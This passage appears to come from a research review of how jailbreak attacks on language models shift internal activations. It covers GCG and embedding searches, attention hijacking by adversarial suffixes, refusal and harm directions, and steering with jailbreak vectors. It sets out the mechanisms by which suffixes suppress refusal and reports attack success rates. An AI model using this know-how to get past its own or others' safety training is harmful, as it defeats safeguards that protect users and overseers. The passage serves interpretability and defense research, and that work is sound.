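L(e* + δ) ≈ L(e*) + ½ Σ λₖ δₖ²

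Here δₖ is the rounding error along the k-th principal direction of the surface and λₖ is the curvature in that direction. An error of 0.3 raises the loss by only 0.045 where the curvature is 1, but by 2.25 where it is 50, which is enough to undo most of a successful search. The vocabulary fixes the size of the errors, and nothing in an unconstrained search favors points where the surface is flat in the direction of a token. The errors also accumulate when there are several positions to round at once.

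Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, measured this gap with an attack that isn't a jailbreak. They optimized a single vector that, placed before a maths problem, made a reasoning model hesitate until it reached its length limit. It worked every time in a trial on 50 problems. When they rounded the vector to the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before the search.

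They then trained two such vectors from different random starts and measured the loss at points along the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near each vector, so both could tolerate small changes. After rounding, the loss was high at every point on the line, including both ends. The rounding error was evidently larger than the changes the vectors could tolerate.

Two attempts to close the gap failed. Zhang and colleagues first added random noise during training, hoping to find a vector that would still work after being moved. The search succeeded even with noise ten times the typical spread of the model's own embedding values, but the resulting vector stopped working when it was rounded. This is probably because direction matters as well as distance. Random noise puts only a little of its length into any one sensitive direction, whereas rounding can remove exactly the component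 that the search built up. Training with noise may also have made the vector larger or moved it farther from the vocabulary. Suspecting something of the kind, Zhang and colleagues then tried rounding at regular intervals during the search. The loss jumped each time, recovered, and jumped just as high at the next rounding.

Text may still be able to do what the vector does. GCG finds working text by searching among tokens from the start, and Soft-GCG finds it by gradually removing the freedom to blend tokens. The rounding gap reflects where an unconstrained continuous search stops. It weakens one simple argument for convergence, that discrete and continuous searches should find nearly the same inputs because they lower the same loss. The two searches could still produce similar activations from very different inputs, since many inputs can lead to the same activation in later layers, but this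 has to be measured.

### Following GCG from step to step

LeVi and colleagues tracked how GCG moves activations in Llama 2 7B, using requests from HarmBench. At intervals during the search, they computed the jailbreak vector of the current suffix (the string that GCG adds after the request) and averaged it over layers. They measured it at the last token of the instruction. The instruction has to include the suffix here, because a token in these models cannot affect earlier tokens.

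The vector changed direction only slightly after step 100. Its cosine with the vector at step 500 was 0.91, and the cosine between the vectors at steps 400 and 500 was 0.98. Over the same period, the shift pointed increasingly away from refusal. LeVi and colleagues also took suffixes from different stages of training and placed them after other requests. The resulting shifts were even more alike, and those from suffixes trained for 100 and 500 steps had a cosine of 0.98.

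This fits a search that picks a direction early and then moves further along it. But the comparison is lenient, because the search continues from the step 400 suffix to reach step 500, so the two suffixes may share many tokens. Averaging over requests also removes much of what is specific to each request. The generic effect of adding any string could by itself produce a cosine of 0.9 if it made up nine tenths of the squared length of every shift. Because the comparison between steps begins at step 100, it cannot separate the effect of GCG's optimization from the effect of adding an unoptimized suffix.

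An appendix reports a correlation of 0.98 between the attack loss and the similarity to the refusal direction, calculated from six points taken every hundred steps of the search. Two quantities that both fall steadily during a search will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other, so this is weaker evidence than such a high correlation would usually be.

Experiments that vary the starting point are better evidence that solutions to different requests have something in common. Searches usually start from a meaningless string, such as a row of exclamation marks. LeVi and colleagues instead started from a suffix chosen at random from 25 that the same method had optimized for other requests. The table shows the results for Llama 2 on 50 new requests.

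| Method and starting point | Attack success rate | Median steps to success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, repeated symbol | 50% | 185 |
| GCG, random solution from another request | 78% | 122 |
| GCG, best of 25 by starting loss | 100% | 2 |
| Embedding attack, repeated symbol | 100% | 14.5 |
| Embedding attack, random solution from another request | 100% | 3 |
| Embedding attack, best of 25 by starting loss | 100% | 3 |

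The medians appear to cover only the searches that succeeded. That would understate the benefit for GCG, because the better starting points also solved requests that the ordinary start never did. On the other hand, LeVi and colleagues gave GCG far fewer candidate swaps per step than usual to bring out the effect of the starting point. A GCG search succeeded if the reply contained no refusal phrases, whereas the embedding attack had to produce the exact target, so the two methods' success rates and step counts aren't comparable.

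For GCG, it matters a great deal which old solution the search starts from. Starting from a random member of the pool took a median of 122 steps, while starting from the member with the lowest loss on the new request took a median of 2. The choice would make little difference if every solution moved every request equally far in one direction. Part of the gap arises because only 44% of the attacks in the pool succeeded, so a random pick was often a failed attack. But a single suffix trained on all 25 requests together was only slightly more successful than the ordinary start on Llama 2 (58% against 50%), and its median was 197 steps. Solutions evidently transfer to some requests better than to others.

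For the embedding attack, a random old solution was as good as the best one, at least by the median. Continuous solutions may be more interchangeable, or three steps may be too close to the minimum for the measure to show a difference.

Also, the target replies all open in much the same way, so a suffix that raises the probability of that opening for one request will tend to raise it for others.

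LeVi and colleagues summarize their findings as convergence to a "single compliance direction". But they define that direction separately for each attack and each distribution of prompts, and they cite earlier work reporting that different jailbreaks use different directions. They also always used the same method to build a starting point and to continue from it. Their results therefore support a shared direction within a method, but don't show whether GCG and the embedding attack share one. This would be easy to test. The tokens in a GCG solution already have embeddings, so an embedding attack could start from them, and one could compute the cosine between the two methods' jailbreak vectors for the same requests.

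Reusing earlier solutions can also help at least one quite different method, AutoDAN, an evolutionary search over readable text. On another set of requests, LeVi and colleagues started a version of AutoDAN from its own earlier solutions, and its success rate against Llama 2 rose from 67% to 92%. This again compares the method only with itself.

### How a suffix displaces the request

A suffix can affect the end-of-prompt activation only through the attention heads. Each head computes a weighted average of vectors from the earlier positions. It gives position i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

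wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, a suffix can reduce the influence of the request without containing anything that argues against refusal. For example, if a head divides its attention between the request, with a score of 2, and a meaningless suffix, with a score of 0, the request gets a weight of 0.88. If the search finds a suffix with a score of 3, the request's weight falls to 0.27. If the request's vector has a component of 4 along the refusal direction and the suffix's vector has none, the head's contribution to refusal drops from 3.5 to 1.1.

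Arditi and colleagues had seen something like this for one string in one small model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied it on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, each time for a single request, and combined the suffixes with 741 harmful requests to get almost 900,000 prompts. Most of the suffixes also worked on some requests they hadn't been optimized for, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60% of such requests.

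Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful prompts and blocked attention between groups of tokens to find out which route the suffix uses. When they stopped the template tokens (the formatting between the user's message and the reply) from attending to the suffix, the jailbreaks consistently failed. Blocking the other routes from the suffix had this effect only occasionally. The suffix does more through this route than produce the agreeable opening that the loss rewards. When the researchers wrote that opening into the reply themselves and blocked the route again, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes.

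They also ran the reverse experiment, replacing the attention outputs at the template tokens of failed prompts with those from successful prompts for the same request. This was enough to produce a jailbreak in most cases. The result supports the common practice of comparing attacks at the end of the prompt, at least for GCG.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes. At a given layer, the attention output at the last template token is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier position. If Y is the whole sum and Y(A) is the part that comes from a group of tokens A, the dominance of A is

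D(A) = (Y(A) · Y) / |Y|²

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. In an example from Gemma, which has 26 layers, the request's share began to vanish at about layer 7, and the GCG suffix dominated after about layer 15. Across 30 requests, the dominance of GCG suffixes was over 1.5 times that of other added text, including handwritten instructions to cooperate. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. This relationship held when only refused prompts were included, so it doesn't merely reflect which attacks worked.

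These results suggest why shifts from different suffixes might partly agree. In the simplified head above, let w be the request's weight before optimization and w′ its weight afterwards. Write r for the request's vector and u for the optimized suffix's vector, and suppose that the meaningless suffix contributes nothing. The change in the head's output is

shift = −(w − w′) r + (1 − w′) u

or −0.61 r + 0.73 u with the numbers used earlier. Any suffix that takes the same weight away from the same request produces the same −0.61 r. The term in u can be different for every suffix. Displacing the request thus gives all successful suffixes a common component, but their endpoints can still lie far apart, particularly since the suffix accounts for nearly all of the attention output in some layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution and left open which directions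 it pushes in.

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) compares jailbreak methods by dividing the attention a harmful request receives during an attack by the attention it receives on its own. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search to about 0.3 at the end. The starting ratio was below 1 because even the unoptimized suffix reduced attention to the request. Three other models showed the same pattern.

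Hu and colleagues had no comparable series of steps to follow for AutoDAN or for many-shot attacks, which put many compliant examples before the request. They simulated one by replacing part of the finished attack with a placeholder token. As they restored more of the attack, the success rate rose and attention to the request fell. The placeholder preserves the prompt's length, so longer prompts can't explain the drop in attention. But the simulated steps are artificial, since neither attack passes through partly masked prompts before it succeeds.

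Lower attention to the request doesn't reliably mean a stronger attack. *AttnGCG* (2024), which presents a variant of GCG that also optimizes attention, reports that AutoDAN's prompts left even less attention on the request than this variant's did, yet succeeded less often. A model that largely ignores a harmful request may neither refuse nor answer it. Attention loss is common to several kinds of discrete search and is a plausible cause of a shared component in their shifts, but a successful jailbreak also needs something else.

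### Searches that aim at activations

All the searches so far that follow the usual loss might resemble one another because of that loss. Another way to study the geometry is to leave the search alone and give it a different objective. Cakar and colleagues had GCG minimize the activations' component along the refusal direction instead of the loss on an opening. For a direction r̂ of length 1, the simplest version of the objective is

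L = (h · r̂)²

at one layer and one token position. They called this version "Single". Another version, "All", averages the same quantity over every layer and every position. If refusal sits in one place, aiming at that place should be enough, whereas a refusal signal spread over the network would favour the broad objective.

With Llama 2 7B and a short search, "All" did best when scored with a keyword list. Cakar and colleagues concluded that refusal is distributed across the model's layers and positions. An earlier version of the paper, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, concluded from the same kind of experiment that refusal is instead localized. In the course paper, *Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), "Single" also did better than "All". The table compares attack success rates in the course paper and the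 published paper.

| Objective | Keyword list, 2025 | Keyword list, 2026 | HarmBench judge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| Usual loss (GCG) | 76% | 76% | 0% |
| Single | 82% | 84% | 4% |
| All | 75% | 91% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed inside the model | 98% | 98% | 62% |

One difference between the versions is that the 2025 searches with activation objectives used a different set of harmful requests for training. If changing the training requests can reverse the ranking, the ranking is weak evidence about where refusal is located in the model. The figures also seem to come from one selected suffix per objective, so luck could have affected them a lot.

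The judge's verdicts are a bigger problem. The keyword list counted 39% of replies to plain requests as successes, although the HarmBench judge found no harmful answers among them. By the judge's standard, almost none of the suffixes jailbroke the model, and "Single" did slightly better than "All". The suffixes changed how the model worded its replies, so the results may be evidence about the activations behind refusal phrases, but not about where successful jailbreaks end up.

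Even if the advantage of "All" were solid, it would have more than one explanation. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that a broad objective may simply give the search a richer gradient to follow. Their definition of the objective is another difficulty, because they took the refusal direction from layer 14 and used it at every layer, although a model can represent refusal along different directions in different layers. The objective therefore penalizes whatever lies along the layer-14 direction in other layers, and some of that may have nothing to do with refusal.

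The course paper also measured how close the suffixes brought the activations to those of a model with its refusal direction removed. The plain requests were about 360 units away from that state and the requests with suffixes were 380 to 430 units away, so none of the suffixes brought the model closer to it overall. Kehe and colleagues took this as a sign that optimization changes the activations much more than removal does. A suffix could still lower the refusal component while changing the rest of the activations, as the searches in the two-dimensional example did. But most of these suffixes failed as jailbreaks, and the same table gives several cosines slightly above 1, which is impossible, so at least part of the calculation contained a numerical error.

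Cakar and colleagues also ran Soft-GCG on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. Judged by the keyword list, the success rate was 58% on the 1-billion-parameter model, 34% on the 4-billion one and 0% on the 12-billion one. They suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions. Vocabulary size can't explain the trend, because the models share a vocabulary, but the search was short and the larger models may just need a longer one.

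The closest thing to a matched comparison of discrete and continuous search comes from a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, gave both kinds of search the same activations to imitate. Akar first added a steering vector to the model and recorded the activations at the template tokens in four layers. The search then looked for a suffix that would reproduce those activations without any steering, by minimizing the squared distance

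L(s) = Σ |a(s) − a*|²

where a(s) is an activation with suffix s in place, a* is the corresponding target, and the sum runs over the layers and positions.

In the main test, the steering vector made models answer in German. Steering Gemma 2 2B directly produced German answers to 90% of English prompts, and suffixes of ordinary tokens produced them for 86.7%. GCG with the usual kind of loss, aimed at a German opening, reached only 36.7%. A continuous suffix got closer to the target activations than a discrete one did, so the restriction to real tokens accounts for part of the discrete suffix's distance from the target. That distance hardly affected the behaviour, so a discrete search can evidently produce nearly the same change as an intervention inside the model without reaching exactly the same activations.

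It is less clear that the same holds for refusal. When Akar used a steering vector that pointed away from refusal, the suffixes often removed refusal phrases, but the success rate measured by keyword list was roughly twice the rate measured by the HarmBench judge. Both searches were also given a target in activation space, so their agreement shows which activations an input can reach. Convergence would require them to arrive at similar activations when each follows only the usual loss.

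## How similar successful attacks are inside one model

Akar gave both kinds of search a target point in activation space. To test for convergence, researchers have to omit such a target and compare how attacks that different people designed for different reasons shift one model's activations. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) did this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests.

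Most of the 26 types are handwritten. They include personas, odd formatting rules, bans on the words that models use to refuse, and prompts that split up the request or surround it with harmless tasks. Only three types involve a search: GCG run separately for each request, a fixed GCG suffix, and a template whose suffix came from random search. All three search over discrete tokens, so the study can compare token searches with handwritten attacks but not with continuous searches.

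### Jailbreak vectors

For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues computed a jailbreak vector at a middle layer by averaging the activation shifts at the last token of the instruction over 282 requests. The main comparison covers four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each model, they kept the 12 to 14 types that worked best. They also tested three Llama models, which resisted so many attacks that only two or three types were usable.

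The average that gives a jailbreak vector includes requests on which the jailbreak failed. One formatting attack worked on only 26% of requests in Vicuna 13B, so most of the prompts used to compute its vector failed. A jailbreak vector therefore describes how a type of prompt changes the activations, and only part of that change makes the prompt succeed.

Every pair of vectors had a positive cosine. The average for each model was between 0.49 and 0.66, and was highest in the two larger models. In the first version of the paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) used 25 types and only the four main models, and found most of the cosines to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The later version added the Llama models, two control vectors and an experiment on harmfulness, which all affect how to interpret the cosines.

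### What a cosine of 0.5 is worth

If two vectors have a cosine of c, a fraction c² of each one's squared length lies along the other. At a cosine of 0.5, that fraction is a quarter, and the other three quarters lie at right angles. Even at 0.66, it is only 44%.

The cosine also limits how close together two attacks can end up. Both shifts start from the same plain requests, so the distance between their endpoints is at least

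√(1 − c²) × the length of the longer shift

which is 87% of that length for a cosine of 0.49 and 75% for 0.66. On average, then, two types of jailbreak land almost as far from each other as from the plain requests. They have a direction partly in common, but at the middle layers they don't share a region.

The common starting point also makes the shifts look similar even when the endpoints are unrelated. If the average activations for plain requests, for attack A and for attack B are three unrelated points, all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The shifts from the plain requests to A and to B are two of its sides, which meet at 60°, and the cosine of 60° is 0.5. Much of the similarity that Ball and colleagues measured could therefore come from subtracting the same plain requests from both attacks.

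The jailbreak vectors could also have high cosines with each other because a transformer's activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, where any two may have a high cosine. Subtracting one activation from another removes most of what all activations have in common, so this is less of a concern for shifts. As a check, the jailbreak vectors were compared with a vector for translating the harmful requests into Italian, which rarely jailbreaks these models, and a vector for the difference between happy and sad statements. Both had clearly lower cosines with the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors had with each other, though the difference was smaller in MPT.

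These controls show that not every pair of vectors in these models has a cosine of 0.5. They are less useful for ruling out the triangle explanation, that the jailbreak vectors are similar only because they start from the same harmful requests. The happiness vector doesn't start from those requests. The Italian vector does, but a translation keeps the content and adds no instructions, so it may move the activations only a short way. A short step in an unrelated direction would have a cosine near 0 with the jailbreak vectors even if the triangle explanation were correct.

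A better control would add harmless text of similar length and style to the same requests. Ball and colleagues report no such comparison, although their collection contains good candidates. One of the 26 types keeps the format of the attack that bans refusal phrases but reverses its rules, so the model is free to apologize. This type succeeded on less than 5% of requests in every model. If its vector also had a cosine of about 0.5 with the others, the similarity would have little to do with jailbreaking.

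Averaging raises the cosines too. Suppose that the shift for a single request is the jailbreak vector plus a part specific to that request, whose squared length is k times that of the vector. If the specific parts are unrelated, the typical cosine between single shifts from two types of jailbreak is

c / (1 + k)

With c = 0.5 and k = 1, it falls to 0.25. A defender who sees one prompt at a time would have to work with the lower figure.

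Reblitz-Richardson's chance level of 0.41 to 0.51 is also relevant here, although it comes from other models and a slightly different position. An average of 0.49 over many pairs is still higher than chance would produce, but the cosines alone are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Subtracting one attack's vector from another

Steering is a better test because it shows whether the common part affects a jailbreak's success. Ball and colleagues took 20 successful prompts of each type (slightly fewer for some attacks on the Llama models) that they had not used to compute that type's vector. They scaled all the vectors to the same length, subtracted one of them at every token position, and checked with a judge model and by hand whether the jailbreak still worked. The success rate without steering is 100% because they chose only prompts that had succeeded.

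They also added each vector while the model processed 70 plain harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates. The ranges run from the most to the least effective vector when subtracting, and from the least to the most effective when adding.

| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Random vector added | Jailbreak vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 0–13% | 3% | 34–83% |
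| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 0–14% | 19% | 43–89% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0–1% | 0% | 27–93% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 0–11% | 19% | 41–69% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 0–5% | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 9–18% | – | – |

A random vector stopped between 15% and 43% of the jailbreaks, so many of them were fragile. But it often did so by garbling the reply, whereas the jailbreak vectors usually produced a clear refusal.

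The GCG results matter most for whether searches and handwritten attacks converge. Ball and colleagues could build a GCG vector for three models, and subtracting it stopped every jailbreak of every type in those models. Subtracting any handwritten attack's vector left at most 15% of the GCG jailbreaks working, compared with 60% to 70% for a random vector. Shared wording can't explain this, because GCG's suffixes are meaningless and differ from one request to the next.

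Some individual pairs did much worse than the averages. In Vicuna 7B, the vector for prompts that bury the request among harmless tasks left 7 of 20 role-play persona jailbreaks working, compared with 5 for the random vector. Samples of 20 are too small to show much about any one pair, but these two attacks may have less in common than most.

The effect of a vector also depends on the layer it comes from. In Qwen, vectors from layer 20 stopped nearly all of the jailbreaks, while vectors from layer 4 left 63% to 74% of them working, hardly better than a random vector's 77%. The similarity between attacks may appear only in the middle layers, or early interventions may be a poor way to control refusal.

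In the earlier two-dimensional example, subtracting one search's shift restored refusal for the other even though their endpoints were far apart. We should expect the same from any two jailbreaks that cross the same flat stretch of boundary, provided the subtracted vector is long enough to undo the crossing. Transfer therefore shows that the shifts share a component and that this component causes the jailbreaks. It also counts against the two-stage model of refusal, in which undoing one attack had no effect on the other. But the endpoints could still be anywhere on the compliant side.

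Subtracting a jailbreak vector might stop jailbreaks by pushing every prompt toward refusal, rather than by undoing anything specific to jailbreaks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, subtraction lowered scores by up to 2.8 percentage points for Vicuna and MPT, up to 5 for the Llama models, and 16 for Qwen, the model in which it had worked best at stopping jailbreaks. To judge how selective the intervention is, we'd need to know how often the models refuse harmless requests, which MMLU doesn't measure.

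Adding the vectors made models answer normally refused requests far more often than adding a random vector did. This result is harder to explain as general damage. Adding the GCG vector made Qwen comply with 93% of requests, although GCG itself had succeeded on only 59% of the full set. But the judging was lenient, because Ball and colleagues took the higher of two judge models' scores, and they did not report checking these replies by hand.

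### Harmfulness is only part of what attacks share

The common component may be a weaker signal of harm. Ball and colleagues computed a harm direction from the difference between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. Most jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from this direction, and successful prompts of every type lowered the harm signal at the end of the instruction. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT.

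The size of the reduction in the harm signal did not track how often an attack succeeded. Prompts that hid the request among poetry tasks reduced the signal more than almost any other type, but they worked on only 30% to 63% of requests. In Qwen, a persona that reduced the signal much less worked on 96%.

This mismatch doesn't rule out a causal role. If a model refuses when the harm signal exceeds some threshold, lowering the signal far below the threshold works no better than lowering it slightly below. The measurement also covered only successful prompts. A type of attack could lower the signal a lot when it works and still fail most of the time.

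A more direct test is to remove the harm component from each jailbreak vector, as Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from activations, and then repeat the subtraction. The table gives the average success rate after subtracting each kind of vector. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the jailbreak vectors' advantage over a random vector that remained after removing the harm component.

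| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Harm component removed | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% | 28% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% | 31% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0% | 30% | 52% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 14% | 35% | 51% |

The table leaves out Llama 3 8B because the paper's summary gives it the same figure as Llama 3.2 3B. The detailed results for Llama 3 8B average about 19%, which would leave roughly 80% of the advantage.

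In most of these models, then, the harm component did a large part of the work. But removing it hardly changed how similar the vectors were. The arithmetic allows this. If two jailbreak vectors have a cosine of c with each other and each has a cosine of −m with the harm direction, their cosine after the removal is

(c − m²) / (1 − m²)

With c = 0.6 and m = 0.4, it falls only from 0.60 to 0.52. A component can be a small part of a vector and still have a large effect on behaviour.

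Most of the similarity between the vectors therefore doesn't explain why subtracting them worked, at least in the Vicuna models and Llama 2. The rest of the similarity might come from the common starting point, or from nearly every attack making the prompt longer and adding instructions. This is another reason the missing control with harmless text matters so much. In MPT, however, the jailbreak vectors stopped other attacks almost as well without the harm component. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is central but isn't the only mechanism. They also caution that a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm, in which case removing that direction would have left some of this information in the vectors.

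### Do successes move toward harmless prompts?

If jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful, their activations should move toward those of harmless prompts. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) tested this with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR in four models, using the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt.

They began with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They kept the first two directions as a flat map and placed the jailbreak prompts on it. On this map, they defined the acceptance direction as the line from the centre of the harmful prompts, c(r), to the centre of the harmless ones, c(a):

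e = (c(a) − c(r)) / |c(a) − c(r)|

The table gives their distances as percentages of the way along this line. A prompt at 0% is level with the centre of the harmful prompts, and one at 100% with the centre of the harmless ones.

| Model | Plain request | GCG failed | GCG succeeded | AutoDAN failed | AutoDAN succeeded | PAIR failed | PAIR succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20% | 50% | 17% | 49% | 59% | 68% |
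| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17% | 53% | 35% | 51% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45% | 48% | 41% | 53% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% | 52% | 23% | 45% | 57% | 55% |

Successful attempts lie further along than failed attempts of the same attack, except for PAIR on Gemma. Lin and colleagues attribute this to weak safety training, since Gemma's activations barely distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. The successes of GCG and AutoDAN are also close to each other, at about the halfway point, although GCG appends nonsense and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts.

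But position along the line doesn't determine success. In all four models, the failed PAIR prompts are on average closer to the harmless prompts than the successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts are. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues counted unrelated replies as failures along with refusals. When PAIR rewrites a request, it can drop the harmful part, and the model then answers a harmless question. A jailbreak has to move the prompt far enough toward the harmless ones to avoid refusal while keeping the harmful request, which may be why the successful prompts are near the middle.

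The halfway point might also reflect where the searches stopped, since GCG and AutoDAN ended as soon as they succeeded. Lin and colleagues let the searches continue and report that successful attacks still moved further than failed ones. This supports a common direction but doesn't show that continued searches end in the same place.

To test whether moving along the line causes success, they then made the distance travelled the objective of the search. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26% to 62%. So movement in this direction does help, and a discrete search can produce it. They also warn that pushing too far can change the prompt's meaning and lead to an off-topic reply.

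### Or into an area of their own?

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, using a much larger set of prompts. They mapped activations from Vicuna 7B for 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful ones and 3,951 prompts from seven attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The attack prompts appeared in areas of their own that overlapped little with the plain harmful prompts. The separation began in the first layers and was greatest in the early and middle ones.

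Gao and colleagues describe the harmful prompts as occupying a closed region, surrounded by a "safety boundary" that jailbreaks cross. To measure this, they found the ball around the centre of the harmful activations that contains 80% of them. If the ball has centre c and radius R, and A is the set of activations from one attack, the inclusion ratio is

ρ = (number of a in A with |a − c| ≤ R) / |A|

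The ratio stayed below 0.4 for the plotted attacks. This confirms that many attack prompts leave the ball that marks the usual range of harmful prompts, but it doesn't show that they leave in the same direction. Two attacks could both have a ratio of 0 and lie on opposite sides of the ball.

In their own experiment, they moved the activations of harmful prompts by a distance r in a random direction, and refusals became rarer as r increased. If a shift in any direction is enough, successful attacks don't have to converge. However, they detected refusals by keyword, so a garbled reply would count as compliance. The steering results also suggest that direction matters. When Ball and colleagues added vectors of equal length to a slightly later version of the same model, jailbreak vectors produced compliance on 43% to 89% of requests, compared with 19% for a random vector.

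Jailbreaks may move both toward harmless prompts and somewhere else. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with harmful prompts centred on (0, 0), harmless prompts on (10, 0) and jailbreaks on (5, 8). Along the line from harmful to harmless, the jailbreaks are halfway. But they are √(25 + 64), or about 9.4, from either centre, which is nearly as far as the two centres are from each other.

Lin and colleagues built their map from ordinary prompts only, so it would leave out the second coordinate. For Llama 2 7B, the map kept about half of the variation among ordinary prompts, and it could have lost much more of the variation specific to jailbreaks. Gao and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which places points on a flat map so that the distances between them match the true ones as closely as possible. That method would show the jailbreaks as a separate group. This explanation remains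 a conjecture because the two teams used different models and partly different layers. Measuring how far jailbreaks lie from the plane of Lin and colleagues' map would test it.

### How far to trust the maps

Each way of flattening thousands of dimensions into two loses different information. A PCA map depends on which points go into it, and it leaves out directions in which those points vary little. If a straight line separates two groups on the map, a flat boundary also separates them in the full space. But groups that overlap on the map may still be well apart in a dimension it leaves out. Overlap on a map therefore can't establish what Gao and colleagues conclude from it, that no flat boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts in most layers.

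Another common method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours. It reveals clusters well, but the distances between them and their relative positions mean little. Multidimensional scaling gives more weight to large distances but can't preserve them all. For example, four clusters can all be equally far from one another in three dimensions, but not in a flat drawing.

Sample size can also change where jailbreak prompts appear relative to harmful and harmless ones. Earlier researchers had often used 100 or fewer prompts of each kind. Gao and colleagues repeated one such analysis, a PCA map of layer 27, with 60 prompts per group and found the jailbreaks close to the harmless prompts. With 500 per group, the jailbreaks were separate from both other groups. In an appendix to the preprint, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared the same two sample sizes on a t-SNE map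 of layer 14. The jailbreaks lay between the harmful and harmless prompts with 60 per group, but clustered on the harmful side with 500.

The jailbreaks still appear in different places on the two larger maps, despite the additional data. The maps cover different layers and use different methods, and either difference could be the cause. The mix of attacks also matters. AdvPrompter, which uses a trained language model to write attacks, supplied 1,872 of the 3,951 attack prompts in the full collection, while PAIR supplied only 110.

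The preprint's appendices also raise a more basic doubt about whether the mapped prompts succeeded. Gao and colleagues describe them as jailbreaks that obtained harmful outputs. But when they tested the seven-attack collection without any defence, using a keyword list to detect refusals, they counted refusals for 82% of the AdvPrompter prompts and 88% of those with a universal GCG suffix. The percentages match the sizes of the mapped samples exactly (82.05% is 1,536 out of 1,872), so these seem to be the same prompts. If they are, Vicuna refused about 59% of the mapped attack prompts for which the appendix gives a figure. The true share may be lower, because the list includes phrases such as "As an" that can also occur in a compliant reply. Even so, the separate areas may show that attack prompts produce unusual activations whether or not they work.

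Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting only successful prompts from each attack. On a t-SNE map of layer 5, the prompts formed a distinct cluster for each attack. At layer 30, the jailbreaks occupied an area clearly separate from the harmless prompts. This could mean that the attacks start out different and become more alike as the model processes them. But the layer 30 map didn't include failed attacks or plain harmful requests, so the jailbreaks could have separated from the harmless prompts because their content was harmful, or because they were unusual prompts in general.

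They also measured the cosine similarity between the successful and failed prompts of each attack. It fluctuated in the early layers and dropped sharply at the last one. For three attacks, including PAIR, the change was sudden and came near the output, while for two others it was gradual and began in the middle layers. Some divergence at the end is inevitable. The measurement also compares successes only with failures of the same attack, so it can't show whether the successes of different attacks resemble one another.

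The first version of the study by Ball and colleagues separates attacks more directly, using a PCA map of the shifts. Using shifts removes much of what distinguishes one request from another, and the shifts still formed clusters by type of jailbreak. GCG had its own cluster even though each of its suffixes was different, so repeated wording can't be the only cause. In the Vicuna models, attacks with a similar style were near each other. With cosines of around 0.5, we would expect both a partly common direction and separate clusters.

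### Which readings survive

The evidence supports a shared direction in a limited sense. Separate attacks share a component at the middle layers, and steering shows that it affects whether the model refuses. The component accounts for less than half of the squared length of an average jailbreak vector, and some of it may come from the common starting point and the added text. For searches in particular, the evidence comes mostly from GCG. LeVi and colleagues found much higher cosines, but they compared GCG only with itself.

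Attacks that share a common component may still move only a short way along it. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras et al., 2025) replaces words with close synonyms that bring a prompt nearer to the average activation of harmless prompts, and stops at the first success, so a small shift may be enough. An attacker who can alter a model's weights might not need to shift the refusal signal at all, because changing how later layers respond to it could have the same effect.

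Successful attacks seem unlikely to share a region in the early and middle layers, where they form separate clusters and their average endpoints are far apart. They may share one in the late layers, although some of the closeness there would come from the models' similar replies. To show that the attacks share a region, researchers would need to measure distances in the full space and include failed attacks and harmless additions of similar length.

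None of these comparisons tests for a shared basin, because they record only where attacks ended. The attacks usually started from the same plain request and often stopped at the first success.

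## Whether separate solutions share a loss basin

Testing whether separate searches end in the same loss basin means examining the attack loss at inputs between their endpoints, with the model's weights held fixed.

### Minima for swaps and minima for small steps

What counts as a local minimum depends on which moves a search can make. A search that swaps one token at a time has a local minimum at the string x if

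L(x) ≤ L(x′) for every string x′ that differs from x in exactly one token

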